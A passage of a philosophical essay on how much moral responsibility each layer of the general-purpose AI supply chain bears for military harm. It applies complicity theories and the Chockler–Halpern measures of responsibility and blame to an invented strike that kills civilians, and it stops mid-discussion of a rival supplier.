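# Degrees of Moral Responsibility Across the General-Purpose AI Supply Chain in Military Use

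## The layers of the AI supply chain and the question of responsibility

A general-purpose AI model is one that a company trains for many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software, summarising documents and describing images. Armed forces use these models mostly inside products that other firms have built on them. *Frequently asked questions* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and support for military decisions among the uses of AI in war.

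Military use of general-purpose AI sometimes kills people who should have been safe. The soldiers involved are responsible for what they did, but several companies also contributed. One made the chips, another rented out the computers, another trained the model, and another turned it into a military product. How much responsibility does each of them bear? Philosophers discuss the general problem as one of complicity, the moral responsibility of someone who knowingly contributes to another's wrong. The counterpart in criminal law is aiding and abetting, which means assisting a crime with the state of mind that the law requires. The answer matters to AI laboratories, which have to decide which military customers to accept and which uses to forbid.

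Private firms have supplied armies with weapons, maintenance and training for centuries. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) predicts that their role will grow more complex, because many AI products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinement from the supplier while the army is using them, and some armies lack the technical staff to manage without the supplier's advice. A company that adjusts a targeting system during a war may therefore know more about how its product is used than a company that sells artillery shells, which may learn very little about where they land.

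### Five layers

The five main layers of the chain are the chip maker, the cloud host, the model developer, the fine-tuner and the operator. Others also contribute, including investors and the firms that collect and label training data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes that responsibility should depend on each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The paper deals with regulated users of AI rather than armies, but its criteria offer a reasonable way to compare the layers. For a supplier, the relevant facts are what it supplies, what it can see of the final use, what it can change, and whether it can stop supplying it once it has begun.

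The chip maker designs or manufactures the processors used to train and run AI models. Its customers are largely server builders and cloud companies, so it knows who bought a shipment but seldom what the chips are used to compute. It can change future designs and choose future buyers, but it generally cannot take back a chip it has sold. A processor in a military data centre keeps working whatever its maker later decides, though the maker can withhold spare parts and software support.

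Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, group chip manufacturing, data centres and cloud services together as infrastructure providers. For questions of responsibility it is better to separate them, because a chip maker's sale is soon over, while a cloud host continues to rent computing power to its customer. The host knows who the customer is and how much computing power they use, but it does not normally read their work, and military customers usually insist that it doesn't. It can, however, end the service. Cloud providers commonly reserve the right to change, withdraw or cancel a product at will (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023, *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*). Microsoft disabled certain services that an Israeli military unit was using, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future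 or threatening the future*.

By training the general-purpose model, the model developer determines much of what it can do, which requests it refuses, and how it handles thin evidence. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) stresses that companies make such design choices long before anyone deploys a system. How much the developer can see and control after deployment depends on how it delivers the model. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can log their requests, filter them or cut the customer off. If the model runs in someone else's cloud, the developer may see none of those requests. If the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can keep a copy for good, and the developer can see and control about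 as little as a chip maker can after a sale.

The fine-tuner adapts a general-purpose model, or builds a product around it, for a particular use such as targeting. It almost certainly knows the purpose, because that is what the customer is paying for. It chooses the data the product draws on, the confidence threshold for listing a target, and whether the screen shows uncertainty alongside the ranking. Hopkins and colleagues observe that firms at this point in the chain heavily influence how people interpret and use a model. A fine-tuner can also stop work, and a product that needs the steady refinement SIPRI describes will then get worse, even if the customer holds an installed copy.

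The operator is the military unit and the people in it who use the system and decide what to do with its output. It supplies the intelligence and the weapon and chooses the enemy. It knows more about the battlefield than anyone else in the chain and much less about the model, because users of an AI service typically have no access to the model and often have little information about its training and testing. But only the operator can call off a particular strike, up to the last moment.

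Each layer is a role, and one company can fill several. A cloud host may also train its own models and sell applications built on them. It then has the knowledge and control that go with each role, and it cannot excuse itself by saying that one department didn't know what another did.

### A concentrated chain

The most recent attempt to map the whole chain, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a few companies dominate it. The researchers used a language model to extract business ties from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. Dropping rarely mentioned names left 4,520 organisations. Among ties between companies, the best-connected tenth hold 85.5% of those concerning computing and hardware and 84.6% of those concerning models. Although 740 firms appear in the hardware part of the network, its ties are as concentrated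 as if about 18 firms shared them equally.

Cen and colleagues also scored organisations by how far upstream they sit. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, scored highest. The United States military was among the lowest, and the lowest on the supply of models alone.

These figures count documented relationships, not money, and the researchers expect that revenue shares would show more concentration. When they checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail. Coverage is a larger weakness, because the search began from 36 model providers, used English-language pages and could not find private deals, and much military contracting is presumably private.

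Where supply is concentrated, an upstream company can have very little influence over any one strike but a good deal of power over whether the army has the capability at all. A chip maker has almost no say in which building a targeting tool ranks first, and Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the parts of a chain that one could swap without affecting the outcome are a less urgent subject for accountability. But a customer whom a leading supplier turns away has few comparable suppliers to try.

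### How far a supplier can see

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an actor in the supply chain cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but past that it is mostly guessing. This is partly because AI providers offer one service to many customers on standard terms, bill them by use, and make few checks, if any, on who those customers are or what they intend.

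According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, members of a chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. Some risks also come from the way separately built parts interact, so nobody could have found them in any one part. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a small example. Companies steer language models with system prompts, which are standing instructions the model receives along with the user's input. Each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt but cannot see the others. A developer might tell a model to express doubt freely while a fine-tuner tells it to return a short ranked list, and neither would know how the two instructions had combined.

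*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. The engineers acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it. Widder and Nafus trace this habit partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the others. They found that people working this way also learn where to stop asking questions. One engineer, working on a general method far from any product, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose buyer used one to make gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." This is the general-purpose defence, the argument that the supplier of a tool with many uses is not responsible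 for the harmful ones. An engineer in the middle of the chain placed the final responsibility with the client who deploys the service. Nearer the end use, a technical lead whose firm built virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that program managers stood between him and the users. Another participant did not know whether the US Army was using the software framework they worked on, and wanted to be told.

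A sample of 27 people, some recruited through existing contacts, cannot show how common these attitudes are. An engineer's sense of having no control also does not prove that the employer has none. At one participant's company, the power to refuse contracts lay with leaders well above him, and he learned from an announcement that they had cancelled two large ones over ethical concerns.

A supplier that could easily have checked how its customers use its services, and chose not to, has a weaker excuse for its ignorance than one that had no means of checking. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers write their contracts to keep control over their services while disclaiming legal accountability for what customers do with them. They also name ways for providers to learn more, such as identity checks like those banks run on their customers and technical monitoring for misuse, though each reaches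 only a step or two further along the supply chain. Military secrecy will sometimes leave a supplier with no means of checking, but a company that fine-tunes a model for a targeting product and maintains it during a war is close enough to see how it is used.

### An invented strike

The following case is invented. Two states are at war, and one uses a decision-support system, software that ranks or suggests targets while a human formally decides. (An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.) A fine-tuner built the system on a developer's general-purpose model, and it runs in a commercial cloud on one manufacturer's chips. One night the system puts an apartment building at the top of its target list as a probable command post. An officer looks at the entry for a few seconds and approves a strike, which kills 40 civilians.

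In variant A, the operator makes an honest mistake because everyone involved believes the building is a command post. In variant B, the commander knows that civilians are there and does not care.

Whether either strike is a wrong depends largely on the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which apply to AI as they do to any other means of fighting. The three relevant rules are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires the attacker to separate civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to aim only at the latter. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions spells out the other two rules. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do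 everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

All three rules depend on what the attacker knew or should have known at the time, so 40 deaths do not by themselves prove a breach. In variant A, an officer who reasonably believed that the building was a command post has not violated distinction. But the review took only a few seconds, and if the unit had time to check further and did not, it failed to take precautions, and its "honest mistake" was careless. In variant B, the strike is unlawful whether or not the building held a military target. If it held none, the strike was an attack on civilians, and if it held one, the case assumes that the harm was excessive whatever advantage the target offered. As the ICRC insists, humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of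 force.

### What "responsible" can mean

Calling a company "responsible" for the 40 deaths can mean several things, and arguments about AI firms often switch between these meanings.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. An actor has it by helping to bring the deaths about, so the chip maker and the power station operator are both causally responsible. Moral responsibility also requires that the contribution be the actor's own in a way that makes it fair to demand a justification. This usually requires some knowledge of what one was doing and some control over it. Blame is appropriate when the actor can give no adequate justification or excuse. The officer in variant A is morally responsible for approving the strike and must answer for it, but may deserve little blame if the evidence would have misled any careful person.

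Courts determine legal liability under their own rules, so it can differ from moral blame. A court may hold a firm liable for a defect that was nobody's fault, or find that a contemptible decision broke no law. Contracts do not settle who is responsible either. In data protection law, Cobbe and colleagues report, the European Union's Court of Justice has consistently held that who actually controls what outweighs the roles that companies assign themselves on paper.

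These senses all concern what has already happened, whereas a forward-looking duty concerns what an actor must do from now on. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) draws a similar line between accountability as a reaction to blameworthy conduct and accountability as a standing arrangement, under which an actor must answer questions and may face consequences later. The cloud host in the invented case may bear no blame for the strike if it could not have known what ran on its machines. Once it reads about the strike in the newspaper, it has reason to find out, and if it carries on as before, its ignorance will not excuse it the next time. Such duties apply even to suppliers that have done nothing wrong. The ICRC already asks technology companies to assess how armed forces might use their products and to avoid contributing to violations.

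*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that any accountability framework should determine who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A claim about responsibility is incomplete without these four things. One party's responsibility does not by itself reduce another's. A developer's carelessness, for example, does not make an officer's decision to approve a strike in seconds any less hasty. Some writers fear that having so many contributors could leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly answer, but several parties may each be fully answerable for different things.

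The two variants matter because complicity requires a wrong committed by someone else. The person or body that commits the wrong is the principal, and someone answerable for contributing to it is an accomplice. If the mistake in variant A was reasonable, there is no principal, so the suppliers cannot be accomplices. They can still be at fault for their own conduct. A fine-tuner who knew that the tool confused apartment buildings with command posts, and sold it anyway, is at fault whether or not the officer is. In variant B there is a principal, and the suppliers' responsibility depends heavily on what each of them knew about him. The quality of the tool matters less there, since a commander who does not care who is inside a building might have picked it off a paper list, so the suppliers may well have made less difference to the graver wrong.

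## Complicity: contributing to a wrong that someone else commits

In variant B of the invented strike, the commander commits the wrong and the firms that supplied him are at most his accomplices. Philosophers broadly agree that an accomplice has to answer for his own contribution, such as lending a tool or passing on information. They disagree about whether his help must make a difference to the outcome, and about how much he must know about the wrong or want it to happen.

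The most detailed treatment of complicity is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. Lepora and Goodin observe that people constantly accuse each other of complicity, though there are very different ways of being involved in someone else's wrong. In a 2017 précis of the book, also titled *On complicity and compromise*, they limit the term to a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that another person commits.

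People who commit a wrong together are more than accomplices. In a bank robbery, one person holds the gun, another keeps watch and another drives the getaway car, but all have adopted the plan and their acts together make up the robbery. Lepora and Goodin call such people co-principals and hold each fully responsible. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their book, applies the distinction to technology. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to whatever harm follows from it, while consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. By that standard, a fine-tuner who built a targeting product in order to help an army kill civilians would also be a co-principal.

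Condoning a wrong means forgiving it, and conniving at it means tacitly going along with it. Neither is complicity if it does not affect what the wrongdoer does, though it may still be shabby. But it becomes complicity once the wrongdoer relies on it. If burglars know that a neighbour will never call the police, and rob another house for that reason, his silence has contributed to the second burglary.

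Someone who merely benefits from a wrong does not help to bring it about either. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, considers a multinational whose profits rise because a country built its infrastructure with slave labour. He thinks the company arguably does wrong by compounding the slave drivers' wrong, but that calling this complicity can be misleading because the company had no part in bringing the slavery about. A company that ordered another road from the contractor that used the slave labour would have a part in any slavery used to build it.

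### Kutz: taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, built much of his theory of complicity on the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945, which he regards as inhumane and militarily worthless. Some 8,000 airmen took part, so the firestorm would have destroyed the city even if any one of them had not flown. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, no crew member is responsible for the firestorm. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, calls this the problem of collective wrongs. A genocide, for example, seems to be a different wrong from the murders that make it up, and no individual contributor is guilty of it.

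*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) reconstructs Kutz's argument that responsibility does not require making a difference.

1. People act together when each intends to do a part in something that the group does. Kutz calls this a participatory intention. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, the picnic explains both errands.
2. When such intentions overlap, what each member does for the group also carries out the will of the others. Any of them can truthfully say "we did it".
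3. People are answerable for acts that express their own will.
4. So anyone who intentionally takes part in a group's wrong is answerable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make".

Kutz holds that a participatory intention is enough to make someone accountable. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity* (2000), he therefore treats each airman as individually accountable for the whole firebombing.

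Two of his other examples are closer to the AI supply chain. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them end up in land mines. Kutz thinks his constant work with the company is enough to make him complicit, even if he has doubts about what it is doing. Miriam, a pacifist, researches a technology that will probably go into weapons, in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only in light of the larger project, so she cannot intend the work without intending the project.

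Pauer-Studer objects that this depends too much on psychology, because some people rationalise so well that they can mentally separate their work from its purpose without discomfort. She proposes looking instead at the norms of the job and asking whether someone can coherently claim an innocent professional role inside an organisation with those aims. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS.

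Lepora and Goodin make an objection that matters more for suppliers, which is that Kutz fails to distinguish participating in a project from contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door has contributed to the troop's project without joining the troop. A chip maker is in much the same position with an army. Taken strictly, Kutz's theory applies more easily to an engineer inside a weapons programme than to a company that sells parts to the programme, although the company may do far more to make the killing possible.

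### Gardner: making a difference through someone else

John Gardner, who was professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, denied that anyone can be implicated in a wrong without making a difference to it. He started from the idea that people are responsible only for their own actions, but those include actions that contribute to what other people do. A man who pays a hitman to kill an enemy is responsible for paying him, and the killing is a straightforward consequence of the payment.

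Gardner argues that to kill is to cause death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. The client therefore caused the death, but only the hitman killed. If the client were a killer too, there would be no room for a separate idea of complicity. Torturing, enslaving and coercing work the same way. On this view, principals and accomplices differ in how they cause a wrong. An accomplice causes it through the principal, who remains fully answerable for it.

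People can also contribute to a wrong by failing to act. Gardner thought that, other things being equal, people have as much reason to prevent a stranger's wrong as to avoid committing the same wrong themselves. But they can usually control their own conduct much better than a stranger's, so failing to stop someone else often does not make them accomplices. Their ability to stop someone else depends partly on how much they know. A cloud host is unusually well placed to prevent a wrong if it knows what its customer is doing with a service and can end that service in the middle of a war.

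### Lepora and Goodin: complicity by degrees

Kutz and Gardner mainly ask whether someone is an accomplice at all. Lepora and Goodin also ask how much blame he deserves. They set a low threshold for complicity, with three conditions:

- the person contributes to the wrong, neither accidentally nor against his will;
- he knows that he is contributing, or is culpably ignorant of it;
- he knows that the principal's act is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of that.

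A person can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen. Anyone who meets the threshold for complicity must justify their contribution, and may be able to do so.

Culpable ignorance means failing to know what one could and should have known. Above the threshold, four things determine the blame.

The first is the badness of the wrong itself, which is separate from the blameworthiness of the person who commits it. Lepora and Goodin show why this matters with a case in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but under duress. Sam is more to blame because he is fully responsible for his part in the killing. An excuse for the officer who approves a strike therefore does not automatically excuse the suppliers.

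The next factor is responsibility, which depends on voluntariness, knowledge of contributing and knowledge of the wrong. If any of these is missing altogether, the contributor is not responsible and so bears no blame for complicity. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame for it.

The extent of the contribution is the most complicated factor. Its main component is centrality, which Lepora and Goodin measure by listing all the ways the wrong could happen, weighting each by its probability, and asking in what proportion of them the contribution would be necessary. They also count proximity, because a contribution many choices away from the wrong is less certain to lead to it, and irreversibility, because an act that nobody can undo may lock in what follows. The extent also depends on whether the accomplice helped make the plan or merely followed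 it, and on how far he adjusted his own conduct to make it work.

Finally, shared purpose, or how far the accomplice wants what the principal wants, also comes in degrees. An accomplice may have several reasons for the same act and share only one of them with the principal.

In symbols, following the summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, the formula is:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

Here R is responsibility, B the badness of the wrong, C the contribution and S the shared purpose. The result is *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame for the complicity itself, before considering whether the act was justified overall. Because R appears in both terms, blame is zero whenever responsibility is zero. An accomplice with no shared purpose can still be to blame through the first term.

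### Two suppliers in variant B

The following scores, also invented, show how this works for the invented strike. Badness and shared purpose run from 0 to 10, and everything else from 0 to 1.

Suppose the fine-tuner's support staff have worked with the unit for months and watched it approve several strikes on occupied homes. They know exactly how their product contributes, and they have strong reason to think the strikes are wrong. The chip maker knows that some of its processors reach the army and has read general news about the war. Nobody forced either firm to sell, and neither wants civilians to die.

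Here we measure contribution by centrality alone. The commander might have chosen the building from a paper list anyway, so we assume that only 30% of the probability-weighted routes to this strike ran through the targeting system. The fine-tuner's product was necessary on all of those routes, but the chips were necessary on fewer because other processors would sometimes have worked instead.

| Factor | Chip maker | Fine-tuner |
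|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge of contributing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Knowledge of the wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Responsibility (the three multiplied) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Badness of the wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Contribution | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Shared purpose | 0 | 0 |
| Blame | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The fine-tuner comes out 24 times as blameworthy as the chip maker. Its greater contribution accounts for a factor of three and its greater knowledge for a factor of eight, so most of the gap comes from what the two firms knew. The badness of the strike multiplies both results by the same factor, so it does not affect the ratio.

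The gap between the two firms shrinks quickly when the scores change. If the chip maker had known as much about the unit as the fine-tuner did, its blame would be 0.8, and the fine-tuner's would be only three times as high. If, in addition, no other processors would have worked, the chip maker's contribution would rise to 0.3 and the two firms would tie. Proximity would then lower the chip maker's score, because many other people's decisions come between the sale of a chip and a strike, while irreversibility would raise it, because the maker cannot take the chips back. The formula gives no fixed weights for deciding which effect is larger.

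It also does not set a rule for combining the three parts of responsibility. The total must be zero if any part is zero, but both multiplying the parts and taking the lowest one meet that requirement. Taking the lowest instead of multiplying would double the chip maker's responsibility to 0.2 and halve the gap to 12.

Shared purpose has a surprisingly large effect. If the fine-tuner's managers half share the commander's contempt for the people in the building, they score 5, which adds 4 points to their blame. That is more than the firm's entire score for contributing to 40 deaths. The formula multiplies shared purpose by responsibility but not by badness, so wanting a shoplifter to succeed would add as much blame as wanting a massacre to succeed, unless the scorer corrects for it. It would probably be better to multiply shared purpose by badness as well.

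### A part that the army used but did not need

Suppose the targeting system located the apartment building with one firm's mapping module, but also carried another firm's module that would have worked just as well. Is the first firm complicit, given that the strike would have gone ahead in the same way without its module?

On Kutz's account, the spare module hardly matters, because the firm's responsibility doesn't depend on whether it made a difference. The firm is answerable if it took part in the army's project, for instance by sending engineers to help the unit find its targets, but probably not if it only sold the module from a catalogue.

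Gardner follows English law in requiring that assistance actually help the wrongdoer, as the firm's did here. The firm might object that it made no difference because the building would have fallen anyway. Gardner considers a similar objection from an arms dealer, who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. Gardner argues that the dealer must still justify his own sales. Those sales replace similar ones that his competitors would have made, but the two don't cancel out, because he stands in a different relation to his own wrongs than to theirs. He could cite the sales he displaced as a justification only if he dealt in arms in order to prevent them, which the typical arms dealer does not.

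The same argument applies to the mapping firm. It added a strike that its product assisted and prevented one that its competitor's product would have assisted, and it cannot offset the first with the second.

Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that swapping one version of events for another is too easy a way of making a difference. If someone gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one, the murder is committed in a red shirt, but the shirt has no bearing on the killing. This is a good point against relying on the swap alone. It has little force in the mapping case, though, because the module helped to find the building. Kutz also accepts that a burglar's friend contributes causally when the burglar uses the friend's tools, even if the burglar could have got in some other way.

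Their real disagreement is about help that is available but never used. Kutz describes a New Zealand case in which a man named Larkin overheard people at a party planning to break into a liquor store, and went to stand watch outside without telling them. He ran when someone else shouted that the police were coming. The appeal court found that the burglary was already over when he arrived. Kutz thinks that if Larkin had come in time, he would have been an accomplice, even though the burglars would not have known about him or gained anything from him.

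Kutz makes a similar point about Judge Tally of Alabama, whose brothers-in-law set out in the 1890s to kill a man named Ross. Tally telegraphed an operator telling him not to deliver a message warning Ross. The court thought Tally was an accomplice if his help had deprived Ross of "a single chance of life". Kutz agrees that Tally was an accomplice, but denies that this shows he caused the death, since Ross might have ignored the warning. He thinks help is enough for complicity if it is of a kind that could have made a difference. Gardner would call help that had no effect a failed attempt at assistance, which may be wrong but is not complicity.

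Lepora and Goodin come close to Kutz here but keep a causal test. They imagine a back-up assassin who will fire only if the first assassin's gun jams, and they count her part as potentially essential even if the first shot kills. They say the same of four marksmen in a firing squad whose bullets strike the heart at the same moment, because each would have been necessary if the other three guns had jammed. By this test, the mapping firm contributed if there was some chance that the second module would fail, though the centrality of its contribution is low. They reach a different conclusion about Dresden. Each pilot's bombs in an ordinary raid usually kill someone who would otherwise have lived, but in the firestorm the pilots' acts taken together were the firebombing, so the pilots did not merely contribute to someone else's wrong.

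The firing squad also casts doubt on Kutz's original argument. It would be strange to say that none of the marksmen helped to cause the death just because the other three bullets were enough to kill. If a person can help to cause an outcome without being necessary for it, then the Dresden crews did cause the firestorm, and the case gives less reason to drop causation from the theory. Legal philosophers still disagree. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, Gardner defends the claim that all accomplices' wrongs are causal against Michael Moore, who thinks that many are not.

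Lepora and Goodin's approach is the most useful of the three for a supplier, because they judge a contribution by what the contributor could have expected at the time. A firm has to decide about a contract before anyone knows which module the system will use. The approach is less convincing after the strike, because if the strike never used the firm's module, it seems more natural to say that the firm took a wrongful risk than that it shares responsibility for the 40 deaths.

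### False precision

A score of 0.8 for knowledge looks much more exact than anyone's grasp of what a company knew. A review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, describes the framework as "a bit clunky" but likely to be of real help to organisations thinking through a predicament. Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as an aid to decisions rather than a measuring instrument.

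That reply is fair, but roughness is not the only problem with the scores. Multiplying them makes sense only if 0.8 stands for twice as much knowledge as 0.4, and nothing about knowledge supports this. The claim that the fine-tuner is 24 times as blameworthy as the chip maker therefore has no real meaning.

Some results do not depend on the scale, however. A supplier that could not have known bears no blame, whatever its other scores. If one supplier scores at least as high as another on every factor, it is at least as much to blame under any reasonable way of combining them. The fine-tuner scores at least as high as the chip maker on every factor in the table, so anyone who ranks the chip maker as more to blame has to dispute those scores or give great weight to the fact that a chip sale is irreversible.

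### Complicity as the lesser evil

Lepora and Goodin's book opens with a young soldier in a war-torn country who asks a medical worker whether he should use condoms when he rapes. The worker says yes, because it is better to spare the victim infection and pregnancy as well, and then wonders whether giving that answer was complicity. Goodin and Lepora's *Grading Complicity in Rwandan Refugee Camps* studies the same problem, whether it can be right to be complicit, on a larger scale. After the 1994 genocide, its perpetrators ran refugee camps in and around Rwanda and used the refugees as human shields. Aid organisations could feed people there only by working with and through the militias.

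Lepora and Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong always counts against an act, but that the act may still be the best thing to do, all things considered, if the alternatives are worse. Mellema (2016) disagrees in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holding that performing the contributing action that makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy. One might also object from the other side that if feeding the refugees was right, there is no reason to call it wrong in any respect.

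Their reply uses another version of Sam, in which someone hands him a match, knowing he will use it to kill a man. The giver intends only to give him a match, but Sam's intention taints the gift, because the giver knows the match will help to carry it out. In their view, other good motives do not remove the taint, and it is more honest to admit to contributing to a wrong for the sake of a greater good than to claim innocence because one's intentions were pure. An aid agency that admits this also has a standing reason to look for ways of feeding people that help the militias less.

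Gardner instead thinks that at least some questions of justification come before anyone is classed as an accomplice, so a helper with a good enough justification may not be an accomplice at all. His view and Lepora and Goodin's lead to much the same answer about whether to help. But his may encourage a supplier to stop asking questions once it has a justification, which is a reason to prefer theirs.

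Shue (2017), in *Complicity and torture*, finds Lepora and Goodin's justification for complicity persuasive in general, provided that the helper does not share the wrongdoer's purpose and can reasonably expect to lessen the wrong that the victims would otherwise suffer. He argues that whether this justification applies to torture depends on what torture is actually like, so he examines the CIA's methods.

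A fine-tuner might similarly argue that an army with its targeting tool kills fewer civilians than an army with a paper list. That could well be true of an army whose officers want to spare civilians but lack good information. It is much less plausible in variant B. The commander already knows that there are civilians in the building, so better information about who is inside will not save them. The firm would need evidence about this customer, not just about precise targeting in general.

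Gardner's point about the arms dealer adds the condition that the reason must have played a part in the decision. A firm that signed the contract for the revenue and thought of the civilians only after a newspaper called cannot justify the sale this way. Companies usually have several motives, so it can be hard to establish whether this one played a part. One reasonable test is whether the firm would have refused the contract if it had believed the tool made no difference to civilians. A firm that would have refused should also want to check, once the strikes begin, whether fewer civilians are dying.

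## Causal contribution and how to measure it

In the comparison between the fine-tuner and the chip maker, the figures for each one's contribution to the strike were assumptions. Computer scientists have tried to calculate such figures from explicit models of what depends on what. Unlike most claims about responsibility, these calculations can be checked by anyone, but different methods give surprisingly different figures for the same suppliers.

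Causation may not come in degrees. Under the basic legal test, the but-for test, an act either caused a harm or did not, depending on whether the harm would have happened without it. The test also fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good. Because the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, the test wrongly implies that she did not break it.

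Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this by widening the test. Roughly, they define one event as a cause of another if the second would have depended on the first in some contingency, meaning a variation on what actually happened. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle's shattering would have depended on Suzy's throw. Further conditions stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause too. Causation is still all or nothing under this definition, but a contingency can depart from the actual events to a greater or lesser degree.

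### Votes and suppliers

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the distance into a number. The degree of responsibility of an event for an outcome is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the outcome depended on that event. An event that is not a cause at all scores 0.

Suppose Mr B wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. If five of them had voted for his opponent, the count would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for Mr B would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If he wins by 6 to 5, each vote for him is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of his six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins by 1001 to 0, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/501.

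Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this definition matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. The exact numbers are more arbitrary. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) admits that the definition is naive and suggests that 1/2^k may sometimes fit people's intuitions better. That would cut a voter's share in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32 without changing who ranks above whom.

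If the invented strike needed all five layers, removing any one of them would have meant no targeting system and no strike. The deaths then depend on the chip maker without any other change, so the chip maker scores 1. The cloud host, model developer, fine-tuner and operator also score 1, as does the power station that kept the servers running, so the measure cannot rank them.

Giving the layers different weights does not change their scores when every layer is necessary. Chockler and Halpern describe two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999. The porch collapses, and it seems natural to hold the first person more responsible. To reflect this, Chockler and Halpern propose giving each event a weight and dividing it by the sum of that weight and the weights of the other events in the contingency. But if every contributor is necessary, the contingency contains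 no other events, so each contributor scores 1 whatever its weight. They remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. That name would have prevented some misunderstanding, since a score of 1 means that the outcome depended on the contributor, not that the contributor bears all the responsibility, or as much as anyone else who scores 1.

### What the supplier believed

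Chockler and Halpern have a second measure, the degree of blame, which does separate the layers. It is the degree of responsibility that an agent should expect, given what the agent believed before acting:

Blame = sum over all situations s of Pr(s) × responsibility in s

Here Pr(s) is the probability that the agent gave to situation s. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each thought there was a one in ten chance that his rifle was the live one.

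Suppose the chip maker thought there was a one in fifty chance that a shipment would be necessary for a strike like this one, while the fine-tuner, which had watched the unit for months, put the chance for its own work at one in two. Both firms have a degree of responsibility of 1, but the chip maker's degree of blame is 0.02 and the fine-tuner's is 0.5. As with Lepora and Goodin's formula, the difference between the two firms comes almost entirely from what they knew.

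The degree of blame therefore depends on whose probabilities go into the sum. Chockler and Halpern consider a doctor whose patient dies from a well-documented side effect that the doctor had never heard of. His degree of blame is 0 when calculated from his own beliefs and high when calculated from the beliefs he ought to have had. The formula works with either set, so someone still has to decide whether his ignorance was culpable.

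Intention is separate from causal contribution. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to it. In one of its examples, Louis plants a bomb under a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance, and Sibella is also at the table. Louis would have planted the bomb even if it could not have hurt her, so he intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella. By this test, a fine-tuner that would have sold its system even if no civilians had died as a result did not intend those deaths, however clearly it foresaw them.

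### A rival waiting in the wings

The assumption that every layer was necessary is rarely true in a real market. Suppose a second developer has an equally good model and would have supplied it if the first had refused. The first developer is then like Suzy, who throws a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his only if she doesn't.

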